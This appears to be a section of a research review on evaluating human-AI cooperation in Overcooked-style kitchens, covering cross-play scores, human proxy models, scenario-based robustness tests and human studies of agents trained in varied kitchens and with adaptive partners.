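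If single-kitchen agents with varied starts did as well as CEC agents, wider experience would be enough to explain CEC's success with new partners. If CEC agents still did better, the experimenters could compare the groups in situations that all the agents had practised equally often. An advantage for CEC agents there would suggest that varied kitchens had taught them to respond to a partner. Repeating the test with hidden recipes would show whether that ability extends to communication.

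### What each measure can miss

Cross-play scores are misleading if separate training runs share a habit, such as circling clockwise. Jha and colleagues trained six agents with each method. If runs were equally likely to produce either direction, all six agents would circle the same way in about 3% of experiments. But if something about the training made 90% of runs produce clockwise agents, all six would match in 53% of experiments ($0.9^6 + 0.1^6$).

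Human proxies have the opposite problem, because they reflect human habits, but only those of a few people. Zhang and colleagues built each test proxy from five recorded two-player games, or three for Forced Coordination, so each proxy draws on at most ten people. A network trained to imitate them has little basis for acting in situations that the recordings don't contain, and an unfamiliar agent is likely to lead it into such situations.

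An agent can get a high score by working alone. Suppose an agent serves six soups when its partner stands still, and a person serves four when the agent stands still. If they serve eight together, they are slowing each other down, because their separate totals add up to ten, even though eight looks like a respectable score. Recording each player's score with an idle partner would reveal this interference.

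Experimenters can also choose kitchens where working alone is a poor strategy. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) selects layouts for teams of two and three by this rule. However, it includes Asymmetric Advantages, and in the standard version of that kitchen each cook can make soup alone.

People can rate an agent highly for being polite, which may be why they preferred CEC to the higher-scoring E3T. A useful control would be a scripted cook that always gives way but otherwise follows a fixed routine. If people rated that cook as highly adaptive, their ratings of other agents would be poor evidence of adaptation. You et al. instead asked participants to rank four agents, which shows the order of preference but not how large the differences were.

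### Testing particular situations

An average can also hide rare failures. Software engineers check a program by running it on specific difficult cases, and Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed this method in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They wrote short tests in which any sensible cook would know what to do.

- Some tests concern the state of the kitchen. For example, a finished soup is standing on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
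- Others concern the partner's behaviour. The partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, so the agent should get out of the way.
- A further group requires memory. The partner has stopped moving, perhaps because the person has left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

The researchers created several versions of each situation and ran each agent 50 times. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the tests of kitchen states and 95% on the tests of partner behaviour that did not need memory, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

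Test scores and average rewards often led to different conclusions. Starting the training games from states in recorded human games improved the test scores, but the average reward with 20 artificial partners stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of imitation models and planning programs raised the average reward, probably because the 20 partners were a mixture of the same two types, but didn't clearly improve the test scores. A high average reward with held-out artificial partners may therefore reflect how closely they resemble the training partners.

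Knott and colleagues first tried testing with real people, but found that people varied too much to give informative results without a huge sample. Rare failures are even harder to find. If an agent gets stuck in one game out of 200, there is only a one-in-three chance that it will get stuck during a study of 80 games. If people played 10,000 games a day with the same agent, it would get stuck about 50 times a day.

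In their tests, Knott and colleagues left out situations with more than one reasonable response. If the partner's hands are empty, for instance, the agent could sensibly fetch either a plate or an onion. Conventions matter most in such situations, so an agent could pass every test and still clash with its partner.

All of these agents trained in a single layout, and Knott and colleagues suggest that true robustness may also require varied layouts. Running their tests on CEC agents would be an easy way to check whether training in varied kitchens provides that robustness.

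### How much the human studies can show

Three of the studies in the table below tested agents trained across many kitchens: CEC, CECP, and You and colleagues' curriculum of low-scoring kitchens. The other two tested agents in the kitchen where they had trained. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* tested SBC, and *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that prepares agents for partners who adapt.

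| Method | People | Kitchens | Play with each agent | Compared with | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEC | 80, recruited online | 2, one per person | 200-step games | Self-play, FCP, E3T | Above self-play and FCP, below E3T | Preferred overall |
| CECP | 73, recruited online | 2, one per person | One 200-step game | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC | Highest | Most adaptive, least frustrating |
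| Low-score curriculum | 20 local students | 5 | At least one game per kitchen | MAESTRO, PLR, uniform randomization | Highest in 4 of 5 | Preferred overall, but not in the hardest kitchen |
| SBC | 40 paid participants | 5 | One 60-second game per kitchen | Six other methods | Highest in all 5 | Best coordination |
| NestRL | 25 | 1, with three recipes | Two rounds of five games | PACE | Highest | More adaptive |

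These studies are a good way to compare agents. In the CEC and CECP studies, each person plays with several agents, so differences in skill between people do not favour one method. A consistent difference in score is good evidence that one agent works better than another for people like the participants, in the kitchens and over the length of time tested.

The games are short, though. In Counter Circuit, even a well-practised pair has time for only about four soups in a 200-step game, so one soup more or less changes the score by about a quarter. A short game also measures first impressions, and a person who finds an agent puzzling for one minute might understand it well after ten.

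The participants are also a narrow group. Those in Zhang and colleagues' study were between 19 and 72 years old, but half were under 29, and all had signed up for paid online studies. Nobody in the Overcooked studies faced the fatigue, time pressure or risk of burns that come with cooking for a family. The results provide little evidence about children, people who can't easily use a keyboard, or people who would have to live with the agent.

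The number of kitchens tested matters as much as the number of people. Environment randomization is claimed to produce agents that can work with new people in new places, but the CEC and CECP studies each tested only two kitchens. Recruiting 1,000 more people for Counter Circuit would make the result there more precise, but would not show how well the agent works with people in a third kitchen. A study with the same budget could give each participant a different generated kitchen, including some with new wall patterns.

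### People who adapt in return

Longer studies would have to allow for people changing their behaviour as they get to know the agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes two studies with repeated games of Overcooked. Pairs of people improved from game to game as they developed shared strategies. When people played with an AI agent, the team's score stayed about the same even though people came to do more of the deliveries and less of the pot filling.

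Biswas and colleagues trained agents for this kind of partnership in three stages. The cooks in their kitchen cannot talk, and they can make three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each cook's side.

1. The researchers write simple cooks that each follow a fixed strategy.
2. They train a group of agents to adapt to these cooks.
3. They freeze the adaptive agents' networks and train the final agent with them. The frozen agents can still adjust their behaviour during play.

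The adaptive agents learned to wait for their fixed partner to commit to a recipe before committing to one themselves, which they did in 85.5% of games. The final agent, whose practice partners all tended to wait, learned to choose first. It succeeded in 82% of games with unfamiliar adaptive artificial partners, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with the fixed partners.

In the human study, teams with the final agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (p = .024). Their delivery rate also rose over the five games of a round, while the rate for PACE teams stayed flat (p = .008 for the difference in trend).

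It's less clear who was adapting. An agent that quickly commits to one salad is easy to follow, so people may have improved by learning its habits. Participants did rate the agent more adaptive than PACE, but ratings are weak evidence of who adapted. Erasing the agent's memory between games would help settle the question. If the success rate still rose, the improvement must have come from the people.

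Biswas and colleagues also trained nine pairs of agents in which both partners learned at the same time. These agents always succeeded with their training partners, but succeeded in only 18.75% of games with partners from other runs. Some of these new pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad. Biswas and colleagues attribute the failures to private signals, but unfamiliar situations could also cause them. CEC agents also train with a partner that is learning at the same time, so it would be useful to know whether changing the kitchen keeps them from depending on that partner.

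### Beyond the grid kitchen

Research on two-way adaptation extends beyond Overcooked. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists studies of rehabilitation robots, shared handling of objects and interfaces controlled by muscle signals. But *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found only seven works in which people and machines truly adapted to each other, and almost none that measured whether this improved their teamwork over time.

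No published study appears to have tested cooperation between people and agents trained through environment randomization when the agent is a physical robot, when the game has hidden recipes, or when they interact repeatedly over weeks. The closest test outside a grid kitchen is still Jaderberg and colleagues' 2018 Capture the Flag study, in which the agents trained with varied teammates as well as on varied maps.
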